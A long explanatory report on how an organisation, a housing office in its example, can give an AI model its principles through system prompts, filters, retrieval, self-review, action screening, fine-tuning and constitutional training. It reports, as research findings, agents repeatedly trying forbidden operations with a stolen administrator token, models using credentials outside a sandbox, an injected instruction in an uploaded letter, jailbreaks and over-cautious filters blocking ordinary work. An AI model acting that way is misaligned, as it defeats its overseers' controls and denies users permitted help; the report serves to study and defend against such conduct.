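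Adherence also declines as conversations get longer. *SEQUOR* (2026) simulated long conversations between models and users with set personas, using constraints from real chats. Accuracy fell over time even when the model had only one constraint, and it fell much further when users added several one after another and the model had to follow them all. One possible cause is that a prefix has less influence when the input is long relative to it, according to the *PrefixMemory-Tuning* analysis.

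When a model breaks a rule late in a conversation, it may have lost track of the rule or may not be applying it. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) tests which has happened by putting a rule in the system prompt, using GPT-5.4 to grade each reply for compliance, and separately asking the model to list its current instructions. If the housing office's model guesses at entitlements but can still list the rule about admitting doubt, repeating the rule may not help much.

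A system prompt may also conflict with other text the model receives. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tests cases where a user asks for something the system prompt forbids, and cases where a tool's output contains an instruction that contradicts the user's. It varies how strictly the prompt states the rule and how the conflicting instruction arrives, including after a passage of legitimate content. For example, a tenant's uploaded letter could end with an instruction to treat the claim as approved.

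This happens more often with agents because they take many steps and read tool output. *OctoBench* (2026) collects rules that coding agents are known to break in practice, such as which language to use or when to stay silent, and pairs them with requests that push agents toward breaking them. The office could build a similar test, starting with the rules its staff most often see the model break.

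Training appears to hold up better than prompting under deliberate attack. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained small add-ons to a model on machine-written documents about a constitution. When the context was long or the attack took several turns, the add-ons resisted jailbreaks (messages designed to make a model break its rules) better than prompts did. The training data contained no jailbreaks or harmful requests, so the add-ons had not memorised the attacks.

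### A 20,000-word constitution as a system prompt

If the housing office wrote a 20,000-word constitution and sent all of it with every call, it would add about 30,000 tokens to each call. This estimate uses the ratio from URIAL, whose 671 words came to 1,011 tokens, or about 1.5 tokens per word. A newer tokenizer might need fewer.

Caching can reduce the cost. Because the constitution is the same each time, the supplier can store the calculations for it and reuse them, as Lin and colleagues suggested for URIAL. The table uses OpenAI's prices from December 2026 and assumes a 90% discount on cached tokens. It covers only the constitution, not the tenant's question or the answer.

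| Cost of sending the constitution | GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| One call, no caching | $0.06 | $0.003 |
| One call, cached | $0.006 | $0.0003 |
| 100,000 calls, no caching | $6,000 | $300 |
| 100,000 calls, all cached | $600 | $30 |

Every reply in a conversation requires sending the constitution to the model again. Twenty replies from GPT-6.2 Sol would cost $1.20 without caching, or about 17 cents if the first call is billed at full price and the rest use the cache. Suppliers keep a cache for a limited time, so an office that asks few questions would save less. Retrieval can also reduce the cost by sending only the relevant passages.

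This prompt would probably add the office's principles in the weakest sense, that the behaviour appears. The model would usually say so if it couldn't work out an entitlement. The prompt may also add them in the second sense, generalisation, because a capable model can apply a written principle to a benefits form the constitution never mentions. The violation rates in *Reflect* are a reason to test generalisation on unfamiliar cases before relying on it.

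The prompt is least likely to meet the most demanding sense, which requires the property to survive both pressure and further training. Adherence tends to fall in long, contested conversations, such as when a tenant argues for twenty messages. Fine-tuning could make the model less likely to follow the constitution, though it can't erase the text, which is outside the weights. Anyone who can edit the system prompt can remove the principles.

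With a system prompt, the office can move its constitution to another model in minutes, though it then has to repeat its tests. If the office later gets access to a model whose weights it can change, it could also use a prompted model to write training examples for it.

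## What filters, retrieval and other software around the model can add

Even with a good system prompt, some answers will break the housing office's principles. The office can try to catch or correct them with a wrapper, which is software built around the unchanged model. A wrapper can screen requests and answers, fetch documents for the model to read, or send a draft back to the model for correction. Most wrappers need only ordinary API access.

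### Filters on requests and answers

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, such as permitted and forbidden. Training one takes thousands of labelled examples, but an office usually starts with only a written policy. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic turned a policy into examples. The researchers wrote a constitution, in this case a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. It permitted explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A model with no training in refusal then wrote requests across these categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translated and rephrased the examples to vary them. The team added ordinary harmless text and fine-tuned language models on the whole collection to make the classifiers.

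The result was an input classifier, which reads each request, and an output classifier, which estimates after every token how likely the full answer is to be harmful. The system stops the answer if that estimate passes a threshold. With both classifiers, the system refused over 95% of new attempts to extract chemical-weapons information, compared with 14% for the model alone. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and used 23.7% more compute.

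The housing office could follow the same steps. Its constitution might permit explaining how a benefit works and restrict stating an amount that the benefits calculator doesn't support. The permitted list matters as much as the restricted one, because Sharma and colleagues found it essential for limiting needless refusals.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the method that needs much less compute. It checks every exchange with a linear probe, which adds very little compute because it takes a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model has already calculated while writing its answer. Only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, go to a larger classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra compute at about 1%. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. The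 drop in refusals from 0.38% probably overstates the improvement, since the team's own version of the older design refused only 0.073%.

A buyer with only API access can't build this probe, because the API doesn't return the model's internal calculations. The buyer could instead use a small separate model for the lightweight check. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, that setup used 27.8% as much computation as the older design, while the probe version used 3.5%. A buyer that runs an open-weight model can train its own probe.

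An office with few examples can also skip training a classifier and use OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that read a policy together with the text they are judging. The office can then change the rules by editing the policy. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model gave the right label under every one of several policies for 46.3% of texts. The test is strict because one wrong label fails the whole text, and a reasoning version of GPT-5 scored only 43.2%. OpenAI says classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and its own models can be slow. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them for nuanced subjects where examples are scarce and speed matters less.

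A filter guarantees only that the answers it flags don't reach the tenant. The model remains just as likely to write bad answers, and any that the filter misses still get through. A filter also can't supply the judgement needed for a better answer, so the replacement for a blocked answer has to come from elsewhere. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes one solution. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request in a restricted area such as cybersecurity, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it. The housing office would more likely pass the tenant to a member of staff.

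### Why most blocks can be mistakes

When violations are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks can be harmless. Suppose a filter screens 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% violate the policy, and it catches 95% of the violations and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless requests. It would block 950 violations and 4,995 harmless requests, so about 84% of the blocked requests would be harmless.

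| | Violating | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 950 | 4,995 | 5,945 |
| Let through | 50 | 994,005 | 994,055 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 5,945 blocks are correct, or about 16%. The general formula is:

share of blocks that are correct = (v × c) / (v × c + (1 − v) × f)

Here v is the share of requests that violate the policy, c is the share of violations caught, and f is the share of harmless requests blocked. Cutting f to 0.05% would raise the share of blocks that are correct to about 66%. That share also rises when violations are more common. The lowest rate at which a model's answers broke a principle in the *Reflect* experiments was 4%. At that rate, about 89% of blocks would be correct, but 2,000 bad answers would still get through. The office therefore learns little from a vendor's catch rate until it has measured how often its own model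 breaks the rules.

False alarms are also a problem for users of commercial models. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's filters to be cautious, and they triggered in just under 5% of sessions. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post on Anthropic's published results, notes that the cybersecurity filters lowered Fable 5.1's score on a coding benchmark by about five points, on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic has since loosened the filters. It recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

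### Retrieval

Retrieval gives the model relevant documents at the time of use. Typically, software cuts the office's documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the tenant's question in the same way, finds the closest passages and places them in the prompt. The model then answers from those passages and can cite them. Captioning and transcription software turns images and recordings into text so that the model can use them too.

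Retrieval is most useful for facts the model never learned or can't recall reliably. Without web access, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8% of a set of short factual questions correctly and 78.2% incorrectly. The housing office's local rules are probably even harder for a model to recall. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes retrieval as a weakness in safety measures, because users can put dangerous knowledge into the prompt after a developer has filtered it out of the training data. This helps the housing office, which can add the facts it needs whether or not the developer included them in the training data.

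Retrieval supplies facts, but it doesn't add the skill to use them. One passage might cap a benefit for tenants under 35, while another exempts people who have recently left care. Even with both in the prompt, the model has to recognise that the exemption overrides the cap. There is some indirect evidence that better models gain more from the same kind of help. When Anthropic let its models keep notes in files while playing a card game, the notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's.

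With retrieval, the office can record which passages the model received and check an answer against them. It can also apply a new rule by replacing a document. But the search may miss the right passage, and the model may misread one it receives. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so when the search finds nothing, the model is as likely to guess as before.

### Draft, critique and revise

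In this method, the model writes a draft that the tenant doesn't see. A second call receives the question, the draft and the office's principles, and lists any principles the draft breaks. If it lists any, a third call rewrites the draft. The office can repeat the cycle up to a set limit, after which a person takes over. Developers also use critique and revision to produce training data, but here the corrections affect only the current answer.

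Unlike a filter, self-review can produce a better answer. In the *Reflect* experiments, it prevented most of one model's violations, although about one answer in eight still broke a principle. The office can guarantee that every answer is reviewed, but the review may be wrong. For example, a model that doesn't know an exemption exists may approve its own mistake.

A different model may therefore make a better reviewer. Cunningham and colleagues found that two checks worked best together when they made different mistakes, as their probe and external classifier did. Hiding the drafting model's reasoning from the reviewer may also help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that screens the actions of the company's coding agent. The classifier performed worse when it could also read the agent's messages and tool outputs, perhaps because the agent's explanations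 influenced it.

The extra calls are affordable. At GPT-6.2 Sol's prices, a 200-token critique adds about 0.9 cents to each question, and a rewrite adds another 1.2 cents. The office's bill for 100,000 questions a year would rise from $1,100 to about $2,000 if no draft needed rewriting, or $3,200 if all of them did, not counting reasoning text. Tenants would also wait longer, because the office can't show an answer until the review is finished.

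### Screening an agent's actions

The actions an agent takes through tools, such as sending letters or changing records, are harder to screen than its text. The command to close a tenant's file is the same whether the tenant has moved out or is in hospital, but it is correct only in the first case. *ToolSafe* (2026) therefore gives its screening model the user's request, the history of earlier actions and the tool's description as well as the proposed action. People find such cases difficult too. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), volunteers asked whether an agent was authorised to change particular records answered "unsure" in 75 of 318 judgements.

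Anthropic's classifier for its coding agent wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to tidy up proposed code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

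Human approval may catch fewer dangerous actions than the classifier does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among routine approval requests. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes. When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason and the agent tries another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to approve actions again.

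Most filters look for forbidden actions, so they can miss an agent's failure to take a required one. In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined coding runs that had produced working software. With the model GLM-5.3, 56.9% of these runs left out a necessary safety step, while 30.0% contained a forbidden action. The best existing model they tested found only 49% of the missing steps. They trained a guard model to find such steps, and its feedback raised the share of tasks an agent completed securely from 6.5% to 15.1%. A housing agent could fail in the same way by sending a correct decision letter but never recording the tenant's appeal deadline.

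### Whether the buyer needs a better system or a better model

If a wrapper can make the whole system behave as required, the buyer may not need to care about the model's own properties. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar argument about safety in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, March 2024). They argued that a model often lacks the context to tell whether a request is harmful, so developers can't ensure safety through the model alone. Safety engineers already work this way in other fields. For example, they assess a self-driving car for the roads and speed limits it will encounter (McDermid, Jia and Habli, *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, 2025).

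This view works well when software can restrict the possible outcomes. *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, a blog post, gives the example of an app that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". Similarly, if the housing office's model can only choose which of eight teams receives a letter, it may choose the wrong team, but it can't promise a tenant money.

Software around the model can also block actions that must never happen. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), coding agents worked behind a gate, a piece of software that rejected destructive requests. It rejected requests in 5 of 90 steps, and no agent got past it. One agent tried a forbidden operation seven times, using every credential it had, including an administrator's token from a backup file. Without the gate, and with no specific rules in their instructions, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. The gate prevented violations,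 but attempts were rare because of the agents' own behaviour. An office that always keeps the gate in place may need to know only that no agent got past it. If it plans to use the same agent somewhere without a gate, it also needs to know about the attempts.

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. The view holds for them in cybersecurity, where what a user can get depends on the system. It fails for deception and similar behaviour, which Anthropic tested in Mythos 5 and expected to be similar in Fable 5 because the model was the same. The filters cover only a few subjects, which don't include a tenant's question about benefits.

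The model's own dispositions matter most when the surrounding software fails. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic tested several models in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) that it had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. An office that expects gaps in its safeguards would be much better off with the newer model.

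*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting. The same seems true of the housing office's principles. Suppose a tenant asks about a rent increase and mentions that the heating has been off for a month. An answer that covers only the rent may break no written rule, so a filter would let it through, and a search based on the rent question may not find the repairs policy. A reviewing model could catch the omission, but only if it recognises that the heating matters. Either the drafting model or the reviewing model therefore has to have that judgement, and the office can choose which.

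## What fine-tuning can add: knowledge and skills

If no available model has the judgement the housing office needs, the office can try to add it by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the result doesn't depend on a search finding the right passage or a prompt covering the right case. The office might teach a model local benefit rules, or how to work out an entitlement when several rules apply. The same methods can also teach values and character, for which there is separate evidence.

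### How fine-tuning changes the weights

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. The chips have to hold several extra numbers for each weight during training, and the buyer ends up with a complete new copy of the model to store and run.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is cheaper because the matrices it trains are so small. A matrix is a table of numbers, and a model's weights sit in many of them. To an original matrix W, LoRA adds the product of two thin ones, B and A:

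new matrix = W + B × A

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer than W. But A reduces every input to only eight numbers, and B computes the whole correction from those eight. That may be enough to change format or tone, but changing how the model reasons may need a higher rank or full fine-tuning.

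Both methods can use worked examples (SFT) or scored attempts (RL). In a common RL method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts each question several times. Software scores every attempt, for example 1 if the amount matches the office's benefits calculator and 0 if it doesn't. It then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

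If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. This form of RL therefore works only if the model already succeeds occasionally.

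Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, worked out how GRPO affects a particular habit, such as checking the tenant's age before calculating:

push towards the habit ∝ share of successful attempts that contain it − share of failed attempts that contain it

SFT on the model's own successful attempts involves no such comparison. If a successful attempt includes a wrong step that happened to do no harm, SFT teaches that step too.

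### Teaching new subject matter

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that models learn facts much more efficiently from text that states them in several ways. Even then, a model that can recall two facts may fail to compare them unless it writes them down first. If the housing office trains a model on its benefit rules, it should probably state each rule in several ways and write example answers that quote the rule before applying it.

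It also matters when a model is first trained on the material. In March 2026, researchers compared using specialised data only for fine-tuning with also including it in pretraining. They pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, using either only general text or a mix in which between 0.1% and 5% came from one field: symbolic music, mathematical proofs or chemistry. Each field had about 300 million tokens, so at 5% a model went through the same material about 33 times. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the field's data, stopping when it no longer improved on unseen text.

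The models trained on the material early did better in all three fields. The table shows how much lower their loss (prediction error on unseen text from the field) was after fine-tuning, and how many fewer pretraining tokens they needed for the same result. It also shows how far early training closed the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the material only in fine-tuning.

| Field | Reduction in loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of gap to the larger model closed |
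|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

The main cause seems to be overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and gets worse at new ones. Models fine-tuned on the field's data alone began to overfit after about five passes through it. During pretraining, the same data could be repeated many more times because it was mixed with general text. Mixing 10% or 20% general text into the fine-tuning data slowed the overfitting, but those models still did worse than models that saw the field's data during pretraining.

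The reductions in loss are modest but can still matter in practice. Early exposure raised scores by up to six percentage points on a mathematics test and four on a music theory test. But fine-tuning alone produced most of the total improvement, so a buyer who can't influence pretraining misses only the extra gain from early exposure.

The researchers also compared costs. Pretraining a specialised 1-billion-parameter model costs more than fine-tuning an existing 3-billion-parameter one, but the smaller model is cheaper to run:

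break-even point = extra training cost / saving per token of use

They put the break-even point at about 1 trillion tokens. The housing office's 100,000 questions a year, at 3,500 tokens each, come to 350 million tokens, so the office would break even after about 2,900 years. A consumer app that handles 10 billion tokens a day would take 100 days.

The best time to add the data also depends on how much of it there is. With only 30 million tokens of music, mixing it in from the start became less useful as pretraining got longer, because the model saw the same data too many times. Adding it only for the last 20 billion of the 200 billion tokens worked better. With 3 million tokens, even that led to overfitting. The housing office's case files come to about 100 million tokens, between the 30 million and 300 million in these tests. With that much data, adding the files late in pretraining may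 reduce quality only slightly, and the office could do this through Nova Forge or with an open-weight model.

It is hard to say how far these results apply to frontier models. The benefit of early exposure grew as model size increased from 300 million to 3 billion parameters, which suggests it wouldn't disappear in larger models. But it shrank when the general text already contained related material. In a separate test on English-to-Japanese translation, early exposure to translated text reduced loss by about 5% when pretraining included very little other Japanese, and by about 2% when Japanese made up 10% of the ordinary text. A frontier model has probably read a great deal about housing law, so the office would likely gain less from early exposure than these small models did. A company with a private notation that never appears on the web might gain more.

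### Skills that were missing from pretraining

A missing skill can be harder to add than missing facts. In an earlier part of the series, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether a model could learn late in training to correct its own mistakes. They generated two sets of school mathematics problems with step-by-step solutions. One set contained only correct steps. In the other, a program inserted wrong steps with a probability of 20% and followed each with a marker to go back and then the right step.

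| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pretraining on correct solutions only | 91.8% |
| The same, then LoRA on corrections | 85.2% to 92.9%, depending on the settings |
| The same, then full fine-tuning on corrections, with as many tokens as pretraining | 96.9% |
| Pretraining on corrections from the start | 96.2% |

The averages include easy problems that every model solved. On the hardest problems in one set, accuracy was 78% for the model trained without corrections, about 79% after the best LoRA run, and 92% for the model trained with corrections from the start. The LoRA runs had about as many training steps as pretraining, so their poor results weren't due to short training. Ye and colleagues concluded that error correction requires larger changes to the weights than LoRA can make.

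Detecting errors was much easier. With a rank-8 update to a single layer, the model that had seen only correct solutions could tell with 99% accuracy whether a step was valid. But when the researchers used this detector to make the model retry after each suspected mistake, accuracy on the hardest problems rose only from 78% to 80%. A buyer might therefore find it easier to train a model to flag faulty answers for staff than to train it to correct them.

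Allen-Zhu later summarized this work more strictly, saying that full fine-tuning also fails unless it lasts about as long as pretraining. In the 2024 comparison, full fine-tuning worked when it ran for as long as pretraining, but the comparison doesn't show how much less would have been enough, so it is weaker evidence that shorter runs fail. The models had also been trained only on artificial problems. A frontier model has been trained on many examples of people correcting themselves, so it probably starts with some skill at correcting its own mistakes.

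Buyers who start from a smaller base model have more reason to check for missing skills. Allen-Zhu trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens or more, then gave them three people's birth years and said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. When asked for the birth year of someone in the second group, nearly all the models were right about a third of the time, roughly the same as guessing. The best reached about 50%, but most of that advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the facts. Housing cases often require the same kind of link. For example, a tenant's benefit cap may depend on a partner's status recorded elsewhere in the file. Allen-Zhu recommends including such examples early in pretraining, which a buyer of a finished model can't do.

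Similar evidence comes from more realistic training. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) pretrained 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. They trained one model only on general text, and for the others they replaced 20% of that text with worked reasoning in subjects such as mathematics, code and science. They then applied SFT on reasoning examples to all the models. They also tested whether doubling the SFT could make up for the first model's lack of early reasoning data.

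The model without early reasoning data didn't catch up. Its average score rose from 26.6 to 34.0, while the models with early reasoning data scored between 37.3 and 51.0. RL didn't close the gap either. After RL, the model without early reasoning data averaged 37.9 and the best model with it averaged 56.7.

The test of catching up was less decisive than those averages suggest. Most of the gap between 34.0 and 37.3 came from code, and the model with double SFT scored slightly higher in science (40.7 against 40.0). The amounts of data also differed, since the other models had seen 200 billion tokens of reasoning data in pretraining, probably much more than the extra SFT provided. The results still show that a moderate increase in fine-tuning won't make up for a large difference in pretraining.

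For a buyer preparing its own examples, quality mattered more than quantity. Models with early reasoning data averaged 45.0 after supervised fine-tuning on a small set of carefully chosen solutions, compared with 31.5 after fine-tuning on a much larger mixed set. Doubling the mixed data lowered one model's mathematics score by about five points. But models trained on the small set were worse at following instructions, scoring 43.6 against 54.6 with the mixed set. An office that trains heavily on difficult entitlement calculations should check that the model still follows ordinary instructions.

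### When longer pretraining makes tuning harder

A buyer can sometimes get a better result by fine-tuning a model that had less pretraining. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. The base model kept improving throughout pretraining. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, however, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did more than 2% worse on several benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and only about as well as the version pretrained on 1.5 trillion.

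To find out why, the researchers added random noise to the weights of smaller models. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining. Fine-tuning also disturbs the weights, so beyond some point the extra damage outweighs what the extra pretraining added.

This effect did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That model was trained on about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller one. The risk may therefore be greatest for small models with very long pretraining, which are also the cheapest for a housing office to run.

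Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, studied four 1-billion-parameter models and found a partial remedy. When they fine-tuned with smaller adjustments to the weights, the models forgot less of what they had learned in pretraining, even after learning the new examples equally well. The researchers trace the forgetting to the end of pretraining, when developers gradually reduce the size of the adjustments. This makes the model's error rise sharply when its weights later change even slightly. If they are right, a checkpoint from before that reduction may be a better starting point than the finished base model. Buyers can get such checkpoints from some open developers, and Amazon sells access to its own through Nova Forge.

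### Whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities

RL clearly makes models more reliable at tasks where software can check the answer. Researchers disagree about whether it also teaches abilities the model didn't have. The answer determines whether the housing office could use RL with its benefits calculator to teach a weak model to combine rules, or only to improve a model that can already do it sometimes.

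Much of the dispute is about a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a question that a model gets right with probability p on each attempt:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of solving a question on each attempt will solve it at least once in 256 attempts about 92% of the time. With a 0.01% chance, it will do so about 2.5% of the time. Comparing models at large k (many attempts per problem) therefore shows which problems each can solve, even if rarely.

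Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics, code and image tasks. The RL versions did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as attempts increased. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version with 128 attempts each. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest school-level problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems. They concluded that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, while training on a stronger model's solutions can add new ones.

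By contrast, ProRL, another 2025 paper, argued that if RL continues for long enough, models start to solve problems that the base model couldn't solve even with many attempts.

This is difficult to settle with ordinary language models because nobody knows everything in their pretraining data. Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided the problem by training a model from scratch on an invented set of rules for replacing strings of letters. In pretraining, the model saw only one rule applied at a time. RL then rewarded it for reaching the right final letter within 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time. The model learned to combine steps. For example, if the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", it could replace "bae" with "a" directly.

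On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. SFT on the model's own successful attempts improved results faster at first, but the gains then levelled off, partly because SFT also taught the model many invalid shortcuts. The researchers got a similar result with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. But in the letter task, the model found the combinations during RL only when pretraining had given it enough practice with the individual steps.

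By late 2026, researchers had also found problems with the original evidence. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, retested nine public RL models under the length limits that earlier studies used. Only one showed a statistically supported lead with few attempts and deficit with many, and that result disappeared after a correction for testing several models. Length limits had distorted the comparisons because base models write longer answers. One base model hit an 8,000-token limit in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for an RL version.

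Yang then tested models on 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens. Two RL models with 1.5 billion parameters, including ProRL's, fell behind their base model somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss. So the effect Yue and colleagues described occurs in some models but is less general than it first appeared.

The average also hides large differences between problems. The base model solved each of two competition problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Yang found that the losses came from the 2 to 3% of previously solvable problems on which RL had made the model settle on a single wrong answer. Of the other problems that the base model had solved only once, the trained model solved most two to seven times as often.

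A model can lose the ability to solve some problems while gaining the ability to solve others, which helps reconcile the two sides. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems a base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which software checks the answers. A lower pass@256 therefore doesn't prove that the model gained nothing. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes a rule for predicting the losses. RL helps when the model's most common answer is correct, and hurts when the correct answer is present but less common than a wrong one. The evidence for this rule comes from one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

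Researchers who look inside the models also report different results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal patterns linked to reasoning that were almost absent early in RL and active by the end. It also found a larger group that RL only strengthened. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RL changed which answers a model gave but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. These results are compatible because the second paper studied one kind of error, while the first looked more broadly.

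The evidence now suggests that RL can build new skills by combining steps a model already knows, but mostly makes existing skills more reliable. The housing office would usually ask for one answer per question, so it would benefit from either effect. It should be more careful about using RL if it plans to generate many answers and keep the one that matches its calculator. In Yang's controlled experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, all four RL versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts, while a version trained with SFT stayed ahead up to 4,096. If the office has good worked examples of a skill the model lacks, it should probably start with SFT, then use RL to make the skill reliable.

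### Where later training has worked

Later training has reliably increased the amount of text a model can handle. Many transformers mark each token's position by rotating the list of numbers that represents it, by an angle that depends on where the token is. Text longer than any in training produces combinations of angles that the model wasn't trained on. Allen-Zhu asked models trained on inputs of up to 4,096 tokens for a birth year stated somewhere in the input. When the input was about 5,000 tokens long, standard models answered correctly at most 2.6% of the time.

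Developers can fix this by adjusting the rotation and training further on long documents. The LLM-jp-4 developers increased their models' context length sixteenfold during midtraining. A buyer of an open-weight model can use the same approach to fit a tenant's whole case file into one request.

The buyer should test such a model with ordinary facts, such as a date in a tenant's file. In a common test, the model has to find one conspicuous sentence hidden in a long text. In Allen-Zhu's experiments, models with an alternative to attention that uses less compute did almost perfectly on that test with 500 tokens of background text, but some found an ordinary birth year only 72% of the time.

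Fine-tuning can also teach a model a new language, although earlier exposure still helps. In the English-to-Japanese experiment, even models with almost no Japanese in pretraining came within about 5% of the loss of models that had seen translations from the start. Those models had only 160 million parameters, and the researchers had 1 billion tokens of translated text, which isn't available for every language. If the tokenizer's vocabulary has few tokens for a language, each sentence takes more of them, so it costs more to process and leaves less room in the context window for other text. A buyer can add tokens to an open-weight model's vocabulary but then has to train the model to use them.

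The best commercial example is in coding. Cursor built its competitive Composer 2 model on the open-weight Kimi base, and Cursor's own training accounted for most of the total compute. That is far more training than a typical fine-tuning job, and closer to the long continued training that worked for Ye and colleagues. Smaller efforts can also succeed on narrow tasks, as the energy company's did with its fine-tuned Qwen model.

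Coding suits this kind of training because there is a lot of public code, and software can test whether a program works. The housing office's benefits calculator can similarly check an amount, so RL could plausibly make the model's calculations more reliable. But the calculator can't check whether an answer about a rent increase should also have mentioned the broken heating. To train for that, the office would need examples written by experienced staff, or a person or another model able to judge the answers.

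## Adding a constitution after release

Constitutional training is one way to teach a model judgement that a calculator can't check, such as noticing that a tenant who asks about a rent increase also has no heating. A model uses the constitution to write, correct or score the training data. Staff still have to write the constitution and check samples of the results, but that is far less work than writing thousands of example answers.

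### Critique, revision and AI feedback

Anthropic published the method in 2022, when developers usually made assistants less harmful by having people compare tens of thousands of pairs of answers. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human judgements about harm with around ten written principles, but kept those about helpfulness.

The researchers start with an assistant trained only to be helpful and give it requests meant to draw out harmful answers. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The researchers then ask the assistant what is harmful about its answer, and it replies that hacking the wifi invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When they ask it to rewrite the answer, it advises against hacking the wifi and warns of legal trouble. They can repeat the critique and rewrite several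 times, using a randomly chosen principle from the constitution each time. They keep only the original request and the final answer, and fine-tune a pretrained model on many of these pairs.

This method trains the corrections into the weights, so the model should give the better answer at the first attempt, without a wrapper to review each draft. For the rent question, a critique based on the principle "deal with every problem the tenant mentions" would lead to a revision that also explains how to report the heating problem.

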